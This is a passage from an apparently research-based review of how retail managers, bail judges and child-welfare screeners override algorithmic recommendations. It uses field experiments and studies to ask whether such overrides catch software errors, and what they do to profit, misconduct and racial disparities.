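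The merchants had private information about the new parts. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealership, so an independent retailer has little sales history for forecasting demand. The manufacturers that supply the dealerships can see which parts are already selling, and the merchants talked to them regularly. For older parts, the software had years of data and the merchants' contacts added less.

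A rule that lets merchants override only for new products could therefore turn a loss into a gain. If new products brought in a tenth of the profit, a 23% improvement on them would raise total profit by 2.3%. Profit on the other products would have to fall by about 9% to produce the overall loss of 5.77%, and the rule would prevent that fall. The one-tenth share is an assumption, but the same reasoning holds for any share.

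The trial tested only one kind of override, keeping a part that the software recommended removing. It does not show how well merchants would do at removing parts that the software recommended keeping.

### Discounts at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, gives its software more authority than Zara does, because the software's price takes effect unless a person changes it. Each week, the software chooses a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country to maximise profit given a revenue target (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*). Its constraints include a maximum discount and a maximum change from one week to the next.

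Category managers, who follow fashion in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can deepen these discounts but not reduce them. They set the same discount in every country, although demand differs. A second group of managers approves the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products and checks only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country. During the period studied, human changes affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

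Huelden and colleagues ran two experiments that blocked managers' discounts for randomly chosen groups of similar products. They used groups because a customer who finds one pair of boots too expensive may buy another, which would distort a comparison between single products. The first experiment covered only the half of the overrides that the software predicted would do worst, while the second covered overrides of every quality. The effects in the table are for products that managers had chosen to discount.

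| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides blocked | Those predicted to be worst | All |
| Products in the experiment | 32,897 | About 650,000 |
| Countries | 12 | 8 |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Effect of blocking on prices | +30% | +14% |
| Effect on units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Effect on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | No significant change |

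The 237% figure makes the gain look larger than it is, because it is a percentage of the profit these products would have made at the managers' prices. That profit was probably small, since it was positive in one half of the sample and negative in the other. Still, the managers' discounts in this group clearly lost money during the experiment.

In the second experiment, the average combined different results for good and bad overrides. Huelden and colleagues split the overrides at the median of predicted quality, measured by comparing the software's profit margin forecasts at its own price and at the manager's. Blocking the better half reduced profits, while blocking the worse half seemed to raise them, though the increase was not statistically significant.

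Huelden and colleagues think the best overrides may be those that break the software's limits. If demand for a coat collapses, the software can deepen the discount only gradually, but a manager can in effect loosen that limit for the coat and go straight to the price the software would reach weeks later. The experiments did not test this explanation separately.

They also suggest using the predicted margins to block bad overrides and let good ones through. This could raise Zalando's profits, but it would use the software's own predictions to screen managers' checks on the software. Suppose the software predicts that a coat will sell well at full price, but a manager knows the style has gone out of fashion. The filter might block the manager's discount because of the mistaken forecast. A retailer using such a filter would need another way to handle overrides made because a manager thinks the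 forecast is wrong, such as review by a second manager.

### Pressures that the objective omits

Managers may also override because they answer to someone whose interests differ from the software's objective. Choi and colleagues studied this at a car-parts retailer and summarised their results in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. A typical store can stock only about 25,000 of nearly half a million parts, and software recommends which ones. Managers overrode 48% of recommendations in the product category studied. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode a recommendation they probably should have accepted, and in another 10% they accepted one they might have improved.

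These figures imply the following approximate breakdown of every 100 recommendations.

| | Managers overrode | Managers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Override justified | 10 | 10 |
| Override not justified | 38 | 42 |

The managers changed about half of the recommendations that needed changing and nearly half of those that did not, so their overrides were barely related to whether the software was wrong. This calculation is rough, because Choi and colleagues are tentative about which overrides were mistakes, and some of the 38 may have changed a poor recommendation in the wrong direction. The managers did improve stocking decisions for new parts and for parts with volatile demand, which agrees with Kesavan and Kushwaha's result.

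Managers did worse when independent store owners put pressure on them. These owners worried more about tying up cash in stock and, according to managers, saw the software as a sales ploy. Managers overrode recommendations for independent stores no more often than for the company's own. But 37% of their overrides for independent stores reduced the stock, compared with 7% for company stores, and many of the parts they left out would probably have sold. A firm that monitored only the override rate would have missed this difference.

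According to The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*, which reports on work by the food-waste organisation ReFED, supermarket staff often override accurate order recommendations and order too much because their performance measures penalise empty shelves far more than spoiled food. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, a study of 19,417 product-store combinations at a supermarket chain, also found that managers consistently changed the automated orders.

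Such overrides are sometimes reasonable. An independent owner pays for unsold parts, a cost the software may not include, and a shop manager may know that customers who find an empty shelf will go elsewhere. In either case, the company should add the missing cost to the software's objective. If the manager is only protecting a bonus, the company should change the bonus, because adding the same penalty to the software would make it over-order too.

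### Two overrides per vending machine

A company can also allow overrides but limit their number. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this with 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company that runs more than 59,000 machines. Software decided how much of each product to put in each machine. The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of three rules: no overrides, free overrides, or at most two reductions per machine.

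Compared with no overrides, free overrides reduced stock by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. With the limit of two, stock fell by 1.28%, about two-thirds as much, and sales did not fall. The limit led workers to choose products for which a reduction made more sense. The gains were largest for experienced workers, for products with high incentives, and for products still in their growth stage.

Unlike the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' laboratory studies, the vending workers had private information, and the limit let them act fully on what they knew about two products. But if a faulty forecast made the software order too much of 20 products, a worker could correct only two. A company that limits routine changes therefore needs a separate way for workers to report or stop a widespread failure.

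*Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) compared stores that received order recommendations with stores that did not. The recommendations improved product availability by 2.9% without extra stock, and managers spent less time on orders. This is evidence that the recommendations helped, but finding out whether the managers' changes to them made the results better or worse would require a comparison with no overrides.

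### Learning from overrides

Overrides can help a company fix its software if the company works out why people made them. In the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, for example, software designed to leave as little empty space as possible tells workers which box to use for each order and how to arrange the items. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time.

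Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why workers depart from the software's packing instructions. Sometimes a worker has information the software lacks and finds a better way to pack the order. In other cases the instructions are too complicated, and the worker cannot or will not follow them exactly. If a worker gives up on a tight arrangement and fetches a larger box, the company pays for it and loses the time spent on the first attempt.

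Their new algorithm predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box, and recommends a larger box for those from the start. We can work out when this pays with invented figures. Suppose the larger box costs 4p more than the smaller one, and switching halfway wastes another 12p of the worker's time. If the worker switches with probability *q*, recommending the smaller box adds an average cost of

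*q* × (4 + 12) = 16*q* pence,

while recommending the larger one adds 4p for certain. The larger box is cheaper overall when *q* is above 25%, assuming the worker then uses it.

Sun and colleagues randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. For the packages it targeted, the new algorithm reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%. The time saving is better evidence of improvement, because switching was bound to become less common once the software recommended boxes that workers would have chosen anyway. According to WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020), spending on boxes may rise, but the savings from fewer delays are larger.

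This method works when workers face a real difficulty that the software had not accounted for, but it could do harm when they override out of habit. Software trained to predict the decisions of Zara's managers would have learned to cut the prices of slow-selling clothes. The managers would have overridden it less often, but Zara would probably have earned less money.

Asking people only for information the software lacks is one way to avoid copying their mistakes. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) describes research on predicting how long operations will take. That research suggests giving the algorithm an expert's adjustment for private information instead of the expert's own forecast, which would mix new facts with a second, possibly worse, interpretation of data the algorithm already has.

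A retailer can also test overrides before building them into its software. It could ask managers to record a reason for each change, then ignore a small random share of them, as Kesavan and Kushwaha's retailer did. If changes based on news from suppliers raise profits but those based on slow sales reduce them, the retailer knows to build in only the first kind. Each ignored override may cost the retailer money, so the method suits prices and stock better than decisions where a single mistake could do serious harm.

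### What profit leaves out

The experiments measured the effects of overrides mainly in money, and some were short. Zalando's trials lasted about two weeks. Blocking discounts left more clothes unsold, and a 15-day trial was too short to show what Zalando eventually received for them. A longer trial could show a smaller benefit from blocking, especially for fashion that loses value each week. This is less of a problem for the car-parts trial, which lasted 12 months.

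Profit also leaves out some effects on other people and counts some as gains. When Zalando blocked the worst discounts, its profits rose partly because customers paid more. Wasted food and the extra cardboard in larger boxes matter to people other than the shop that pays for them. A manager who overrides a recommendation to benefit customers or the environment may lower profits without making a mistake.

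Short trials are also likely to miss rare failures. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite automated pricing that listed a textbook at $23 million, and a fault that reduced thousands of products to £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Suppose managers' needless overrides cost a retailer £1,000 a day, but the managers would also prevent a pricing failure that would cost £1 million. If such a failure happened once every 1,000 days on average, the savings would equal the cost of the overrides. A 14-day trial would have only about a 1.4% chance of including one, and without one it would measure only the cost of the overrides. A retailer could address both risks by restricting managers' routine price changes but letting them stop the software when its prices are plainly absurd.

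## Judges who depart from pretrial risk recommendations

Retailers can measure the value of overrides by ignoring some of them at random, but courts can't do this with judges' rulings. When a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released, nobody sees the mistake. Researchers have still learned a good deal from American bail decisions, because the law gives many bail judges a narrow goal and courts often assign cases to judges almost at random.

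### From a score to a recommendation

After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial or hold them in jail. The main risks of release are that the defendant misses a court date or commits another crime. Researchers call either event pretrial misconduct and usually measure new crimes by new arrests.

Many courts give judges a score that predicts a defendant's pretrial risks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city whose software awards points for characteristics such as age at first arrest, past convictions and pending charges. The software sorts the totals for the risk of a new arrest, which range from 0 to 30, into six bands. It recommends detention for everyone in the top band, about 16% of cases, and release for the rest, usually with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

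The score itself is only a prediction, and the cut-off turns it into a recommendation. Setting a cut-off amounts to solving a constrained problem. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that defendant *i* commits misconduct if released, and let *xᵢ* be 1 for release and 0 for detention. If the court wants to release a share *R* of *N* defendants, the problem is:

minimise Σ *pᵢxᵢ*

subject to Σ *xᵢ* = *RN*.

The court minimizes expected misconduct by releasing people in order of risk, lowest first, until it meets the quota. If four defendants have risks of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% and the court must release three, it detains the fourth and expects 0.35 cases of misconduct. The shadow price of the quota is 0.20, the risk of the last person released.

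A judge can reject this recommendation for two reasons. The judge may trust the software's ranking but want to release more or fewer people, or may think the software has ranked the defendants wrongly, perhaps because the file mentions a threat to a witness. Only the second reason implies that the judge can predict better than the software, so a fair test of that claim has to control for differences in leniency.

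### Mistakes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of those released commit misconduct. The other 20 are in jail, so nobody can observe what they would have done if released. Perhaps all of them would have committed misconduct, or perhaps none would have and all 20 detentions were needless. The judge's decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data, which is known as the selective labels problem. We therefore cannot calculate a catch rate from court records.

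The estimated share of judges who do worse than the algorithm depends heavily on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues tried both extremes, assuming first that all of them would have behaved well and then that all would have behaved badly, and found that the share could be anywhere between 0% and 98%.

If judges also act on facts outside the risk score, such as a threat to a witness, the people they detain differ from the people they release even when their scores match (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026, in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in courts). Assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score therefore ignores the private information that might justify an override.

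### Judge and algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020. In these cases, 83% of defendants went free before trial. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, for a total override rate of 18%. Because the software recommends release far more often, the numbers of overrides in each direction were similar. Of every 1,000 defendants, about 100 stayed in jail against the recommendation and about 85 went free against it. The study counts people who could not pay their bail as detained, so some overrides of release recommendations may reflect a defendant's poverty more than a judge's wish to detain.

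The court sits day and night, and its judges work in rotation. Among people arrested at about the same time, chance therefore largely determines who faces a lenient judge and who faces a strict one. This lets the researchers estimate the missing outcomes in four steps.

1. They take all defendants whose scores fall below some cut-off. The most lenient judges release nearly all of these people, so their records show how nearly the whole group behaves.
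2. They plot each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those released, fit a line, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The result is an estimate of misconduct if everyone in the group went free. It is 13.8% for defendants the software would release and 14.7% for all defendants.
3. They repeat this for other cut-offs, to find how the algorithm would perform at any release rate from just under 70% to 100%.
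4. They compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

If *Mⱼ* is the misconduct rate among the people judge *j* releases, and *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎ is the rate if the algorithm had released the same share, the measure is

Δ*Mⱼ* = *Mⱼ* − *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎.

A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but uses a different cut-off has a Δ*M* of zero. A positive Δ*M* means that the judge's own choices about whom to release raised the misconduct rate. For example, if a judge releases about 84.5% of defendants, the same share the software recommends, and 16% of those released commit misconduct, the judge's Δ*M* is 2.2 percentage points, because the algorithm's rate would have been 13.8%.

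On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants, though the margin of error runs from roughly 40% to 97%. The 90% estimate is firmer. It barely changed when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or offences weighted by their cost to society, and it rose to 95% when they replaced the city's simple points system with a machine-learning model. The 90% and 10% estimates are the same in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

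According to the paper, releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. But this is a rate per person released, and the number of incidents would still have risen, from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants. The figures also imply that the detained defendants would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9% if released, which would mean that judges detained safer people than they released. But so few people were detained that the margin of error on that 9% is more than 10 points either way, so the judges may in fact have detained somewhat riskier people.

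Other research finds the same kind of errors but makes more cautious claims about how many judges make them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Rambachan (2024) used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and concluded that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction errors. Because 20% is a minimum, it doesn't contradict the 90% figure, but it shows how much the 90% figure depends on knowing the judge's goal.

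### What the better judges did differently

High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates. Angelova and colleagues put every judge who was at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm in the low-skill group and all the others in the high-skill group. The high-skill group therefore includes some judges who may not beat the algorithm. Its misconduct rates averaged 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's were 3.5 points above. Both groups overrode at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on the factors the software uses. Experience, party, sex, race and a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

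The high-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used private information. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the software's inputs, then estimated how well the judges would have performed if they had followed those predictions. Both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, so whatever else they took into account helped, while the low-skill judges' actual decisions were worse.

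Low-skill judges seem to have misweighed information in the case files. They were more reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, which are weak predictors of misconduct. They were more willing to release people with a violent charge against an adult or a warning from the pretrial officer, both of which predict misconduct. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than high-skill judges, who more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. If those conditions prevented misconduct, some of the high-skill judges' apparent advantage in prediction came from helping the people they released.

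Low-skill judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case before them. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants but did not change significantly for white defendants. Most of the additional detentions were of people the software had rated low-risk, and misconduct among those released did not measurably fall. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

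### Kentucky's judges return to their habits

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases from the state in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In the first months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), but more than half of this increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

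Total releases rose only slightly even at first, presumably because many people who no longer had to post bail would otherwise have paid it and been released. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased, and Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities. Criminal Legal News reports that changes in the law gave judges more room to ignore the recommendations, so habit may not explain the whole reversal.

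The judges relied on the tool less as they got used to it, which is the opposite of what automation bias would predict, and the state's effort to reduce its jail population was set back. A before-and-after comparison cannot show whether their individual overrides were sound.

### Who gets the benefit of a recommendation

Kentucky's judges also appear to have treated Black and white defendants with the same risk label differently. The economist Alex Albright studied race and overrides in the state in 2019. Criminal Legal News, which credits the study to Stevenson, reports that judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. It says they tended to read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants but as a warning for Black defendants. This is compatible with Stevenson's finding that the tool left disparities unchanged, because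 judges may have made the same distinction before they had the scores. Some of the gap could also come from differences between cases that the label does not capture.

Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. It uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. An earlier draft, Albright (2024), put the increase at 50% and proposed that it occurs because recommendations give judges "reputational cover". If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can point to the software's recommendation.

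The public can see when a judge wrongly releases someone, but a wrongful detention leaves no evidence, because no one can observe what a detained person would have done if released (the "selective labels" problem). A judge who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to detain too many people. A recommendation to release partly offsets this incentive by giving the judge cover if the release goes wrong. A recommendation to detain strengthens it, because a judge who releases the defendant anyway takes the whole risk personally.

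### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of showing a judge risk scores in real cases. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and used the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates risk from age and eight facts about criminal history. Court staff worked out the scores for every case, but the judge received a printout with the scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police affidavit about the incident and sometimes heard about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

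The early results cover 1,891 cases, each followed for a year. A signature bond releases a defendant on a written promise to return, while a cash bond requires a deposit.

| | Judge not shown the scores (943 cases) | Judge shown the scores (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Smaller cash bond | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bond above $1,000 | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
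| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The scores made almost no difference to the decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the scores made decisions more lenient for women, and stricter for men with high scores. In the raw figures, the share of women given a signature bond rose from 79% to 84%, and the share of men fell from 74% to 72%, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Racial differences hardly changed.

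According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a later analysis of the trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that decisions agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time when the judge saw it. Most of that agreement would probably have occurred anyway, because the mix of bonds was almost the same when the judge did not see the recommendation. An auditor could therefore be wrong to take the 70% figure as evidence that the judge relied on the software.

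The same later analysis found that always following the recommendations would have misclassified more defendants than the judge did and imposed cash bail unnecessarily on more people. This seems to conflict with the mid-Atlantic study because the two studies made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as issued, including a cut-off that may have been too strict. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of the cut-off by comparing the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate. A tool can rank people well by risk and still recommend jail or cash bail too often. A judge who overrides such a tool towards leniency is mainly correcting the rule that turns its predictions into recommendations, rather than the predictions themselves.

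The trial also measured something narrower than Albright did, namely the combined effect of scores and a recommendation in one county where three-quarters of defendants already received the most lenient bond. Albright's figure concerns marginal cases, where a push towards leniency can have the most effect.

### What the test of accuracy leaves out

Judges might reply that preventing misconduct is only part of their job. They also protect liberty, respond to individual circumstances, and answer publicly for their decisions. The software's objective includes none of these.

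Comparing decisions at equal release rates answers part of the argument about liberty, because the test does not penalise a judge for releasing 95% of defendants in the belief that jail before trial should be rare. It does penalise a judge for choosing whom to release on grounds other than risk. Suppose a judge releases a single mother with a 20% risk and detains a man with a 15% risk and no dependants. Detention would do more harm in her case, but the test counts the choice as a bad prediction. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, not that harm. Someone who thinks the law is too narrow may still defend the judge.

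Angelova and colleagues tested whether low-skill judges were giving up accuracy to pursue other aims. If these judges were being lenient towards a particular group, they should do as well as the algorithm within each group. But within every group examined, by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The less accurate judges were not sacrificing accuracy for racial equality either, because the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial disparities. These tests do not cover family circumstances or health, where the case for mercy may be strongest.

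In principle, judges can use overrides to account for a defendant's individual circumstances, but this city's judges usually give these little attention. They usually decide from the written report before they speak to anyone. The defendant then appears by video from jail for a hearing that generally lasts less than five minutes, and the judge typically asks no questions. Judges might make better overrides if they had the time and information to learn about each defendant. The study cannot rule this out, but it does show that judges can have the right to override recommendations while giving each defendant little individual attention.

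Accountability is the hardest of the three to measure. Defendants can appeal a judge's ruling, and voters or superiors can remove a judge, but a points table cannot be held accountable. The law may also require a person to decide, whatever the effect on accuracy. But judges can weaken the accountability they are supposed to provide by citing a score as cover when it supports their decision and ignoring it otherwise. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes how they cited scores selectively to justify punitive conditions while under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny.

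These replies give good reasons to keep a judge in charge of bail, but they do not show that judges catch the software's errors, which is the usual reason for trusting the arrangement. They are stronger in sentencing, where the law lets judges consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Even there, some departures are hard to defend. Virginia gives judges risk-based sentencing advice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac found that age, employment and marital status predicted more lenient departures from it, while Black defendants received longer sentences. A judge can give a principled reason for mercy towards a young defendant, but not for the racial difference.

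### Selecting, training and informing judges

A court could reserve overrides for the few judges who make them well, since this skill seems to last. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between skill in the two halves, after allowing for statistical noise. Misconduct was 3.5 points above the algorithm's rate for low-skill judges, 1.5 points below it for high-skill judges and 2.4 points above it on average, which implies that low-skill judges handled about 78% of cases. If they had followed the algorithm's ranking at their existing release rates while high-skill judges kept their discretion, overall misconduct would have been roughly 0.3 points below the algorithm's rate. Nearly all of that improvement comes from restricting the low-skill judges.

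Even that small addition may be an overestimate, because the researchers used the same data to sort the judges and to measure the gap. They also warn that the figures for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show which judges are good. A court that ranked its judges this way would misjudge some of them, and the others might conclude that agreeing with the software is the safest way to protect their careers.

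The evidence for training judges is weaker. Angelova and colleagues surveyed 28 of the judges about what they consider when setting money bail. High-skill judges gave less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. The researchers suggest teaching other judges to do the same. But the study did not test any training, and these habits may not be why the high-skill judges make better decisions.

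Some experimental evidence suggests that feedback improves predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that laypeople predicted reoffending fairly well in an experiment where they learned immediately whether they were right, and considerably worse in experiments without immediate feedback. Judges wait months to learn how the defendants they release behave, and never learn how those they detain would have behaved. A court could partly make up for this by telling judges how often similar defendants avoided misconduct when colleagues released them. It should give overall figures rather than individual cases, since hearing about one violent case made the low-skill judges detain more people with no measurable benefit.

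A court could also change the recommendations themselves, for example by designing them for the cases in which judges are unsure, the approach that worked best in McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring experiment. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the facts that skilled judges use. A court could test any of these changes by introducing it for randomly chosen judges and comparing their later decisions with their colleagues' at the same release rate. The trial would need to run for several years, because the results from the first few months in Kentucky were misleading.

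## Child welfare screeners who were shown wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses software to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. From August 2016 to December 2017, a computer fault sometimes caused the software to display miscalculated risk scores. This provided a set of known errors to study, which court records rarely do. Researchers later worked out the correct scores and checked whether the wrong ones had misled the staff.

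### A score with a default attached

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses hundreds of items of county data, such as earlier child welfare cases and criminal records. Its first version contained two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Each model scored every child from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score in the family. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a family in which one child scores 1 and 15 and another scores 10 and 3, so the screen displays 15.

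A caseworker takes the call, looks up the family's records, and recommends whether to investigate before running the tool. A supervisor then reads the report and the score and makes the final decision. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse, so the tool can affect only the remaining reports, which concern a risk of harm.

A foster-care score of 18 or more puts a "mandatory screen-in" flag on the case. The flag is a default that a supervisor can lift by recording and reviewing the reasons. In the first version of the tool, staff needed no such justification to investigate a family with a low score.

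The tool changed which families the county investigated. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the county still investigated about 45% of cases overall, probably because it investigates as many as it has staff for. But among cases whose scores called for a flag, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. A larger share of investigations also led to services for the family, which suggests the county was choosing cases somewhat better.

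### Reconstructing the correct scores

The errors came from the database queries that supplied the models with facts about each family. Some queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with several earlier cases could appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff had seen with scores recalculated from the correct inputs. Their data cover 11,802 reports on which staff had a choice.

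Most errors were small, and the displayed score usually matched the correct one or came close. The "correct" score is the one the model should have produced, which could still be wrong about the child. A few scores also differed because the facts changed after the call, for example when a different adult turned out to be the alleged perpetrator.

Suppose two cases both display a score of 13, but one should have displayed 18. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a large difference in how often staff investigated these two kinds of case. Staff who simply followed the tool would have investigated both equally often.

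| Score that staff saw | Share of cases investigated |
|---|---|
| 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| 11–15, all other cases | around 30% |
| Mandatory flag, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory flag displayed in error | 57% |

The additional investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11–15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services, compared with 15% of the others. When a case should have carried a flag, staff also investigated it about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

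### Missed dangers and false alarms

Staff were much less successful at catching false alarms. They declined to investigate 43% of wrongly flagged cases, but they also declined 34% of all flagged cases, so their overrides only weakly separated wrong flags from correct ones.

Even that difference is uncertain. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up by the same team, counted only 41 wrongly flagged cases, so the margin of error on a figure like 57% is about 15 percentage points either way. Among cases with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were nearly two and a half times as high for those wrongly flagged, after adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. This result missed the team's strict threshold for statistical significance. Investigations of wrongly flagged cases also seemed less likely to lead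 to services. Fogliato and colleagues read this as a hint of automation bias.

The rule may have contributed. A supervisor had to justify ignoring a flag, but nobody needed permission to investigate a family whose flag was missing. Supervisors may also have feared blame if they dismissed a flagged case and the child later came to harm, much as judges may fear blame for releasing someone the software recommended detaining.

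### What a real fault can test

An auditor cannot tell from an override rate whether the rejected recommendations were wrong. In Allegheny, even the rate is hard to determine. Cheng and colleagues report that supervisors overrode the flag for 21% of flagged children, compared with 34% of flagged cases in the earlier study. But they used corrected scores, covered a longer period and counted children instead of reports.

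Because of the fault, researchers had a separate record of which scores were wrong and could estimate something close to a catch rate. The staff were also making actual decisions about children, with no experimenter present. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers could not ethically have shown staff wrong scores on purpose in a trial. Planting errors is easier to justify where a mistake would do little harm.

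But Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the errors from other facts about the case, so families with wrong scores differed from the rest. Among cases with the same correct score, staff had about 70% higher odds of investigating those shown with a score that was too low than those shown with the correct one. If staff had only been correcting for the error, they would have treated both groups alike. The cases with scores that were too low were probably more dangerous than even the correct score suggested, and staff may have responded to details of the call without suspecting that the score was wrong.

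Staff were also well placed to catch this kind of error. When a query wrongly returned zero, the family's correct history was still in the county's records, and the caseworker could look it up. Many screeners had learned to do this before the tool existed. If the records themselves had been wrong, the tool and the caseworker would have made the same mistake. It is also unclear whether people hired after the tool arrived would have done as well. Bainbridge raised the same worry about operators who have never run a plant by hand.

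Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and they rarely changed a decision to match a score. If Allegheny's staff did the same, the large difference at displayed scores of 11–15 may show only that they ignored the number. Ignoring scores would prevent wrong ones from misleading staff, but it would also prevent correct ones from helping them.

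Staff also corrected individual decisions, but the fault continued and affected scores for about 17 months. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the screen showed only a score, not the facts behind it. A caseworker who saw "earlier cases: 0" for a family they knew well might have reported the problem. The researchers also warn that staff might have trusted such a summary and stopped checking the original records.

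Other agencies could learn from their own faults in the same way if they saved every displayed score, the inputs behind it and the final decision, and if they admitted that the faults had happened. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise Allegheny for disclosing its fault. They say such faults are common but organisations rarely disclose them.

### Overrides and the gap between Black and white children

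Cheng and colleagues examined how the staff's departures from the tool affected racial disparities. They compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more and no others. In their first analysis, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 20 percentage points under the policy and 9 under the staff's decisions.

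The county then supplied better data, and the team repeated the analysis. The table shows the new figures from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
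| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Imaginary policy, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The staff therefore prevented the wider gap that automatic decisions would have caused, but the gap hardly changed from its level before the tool. The comparison has a weakness, because on the new data automatic decisions would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, while the staff investigated about 47%. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the number of investigations constant, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges' release rates. They still found a gap of 15 points for the tool alone and 9 for the staff, this time between reports that involved a Black child and all other reports.

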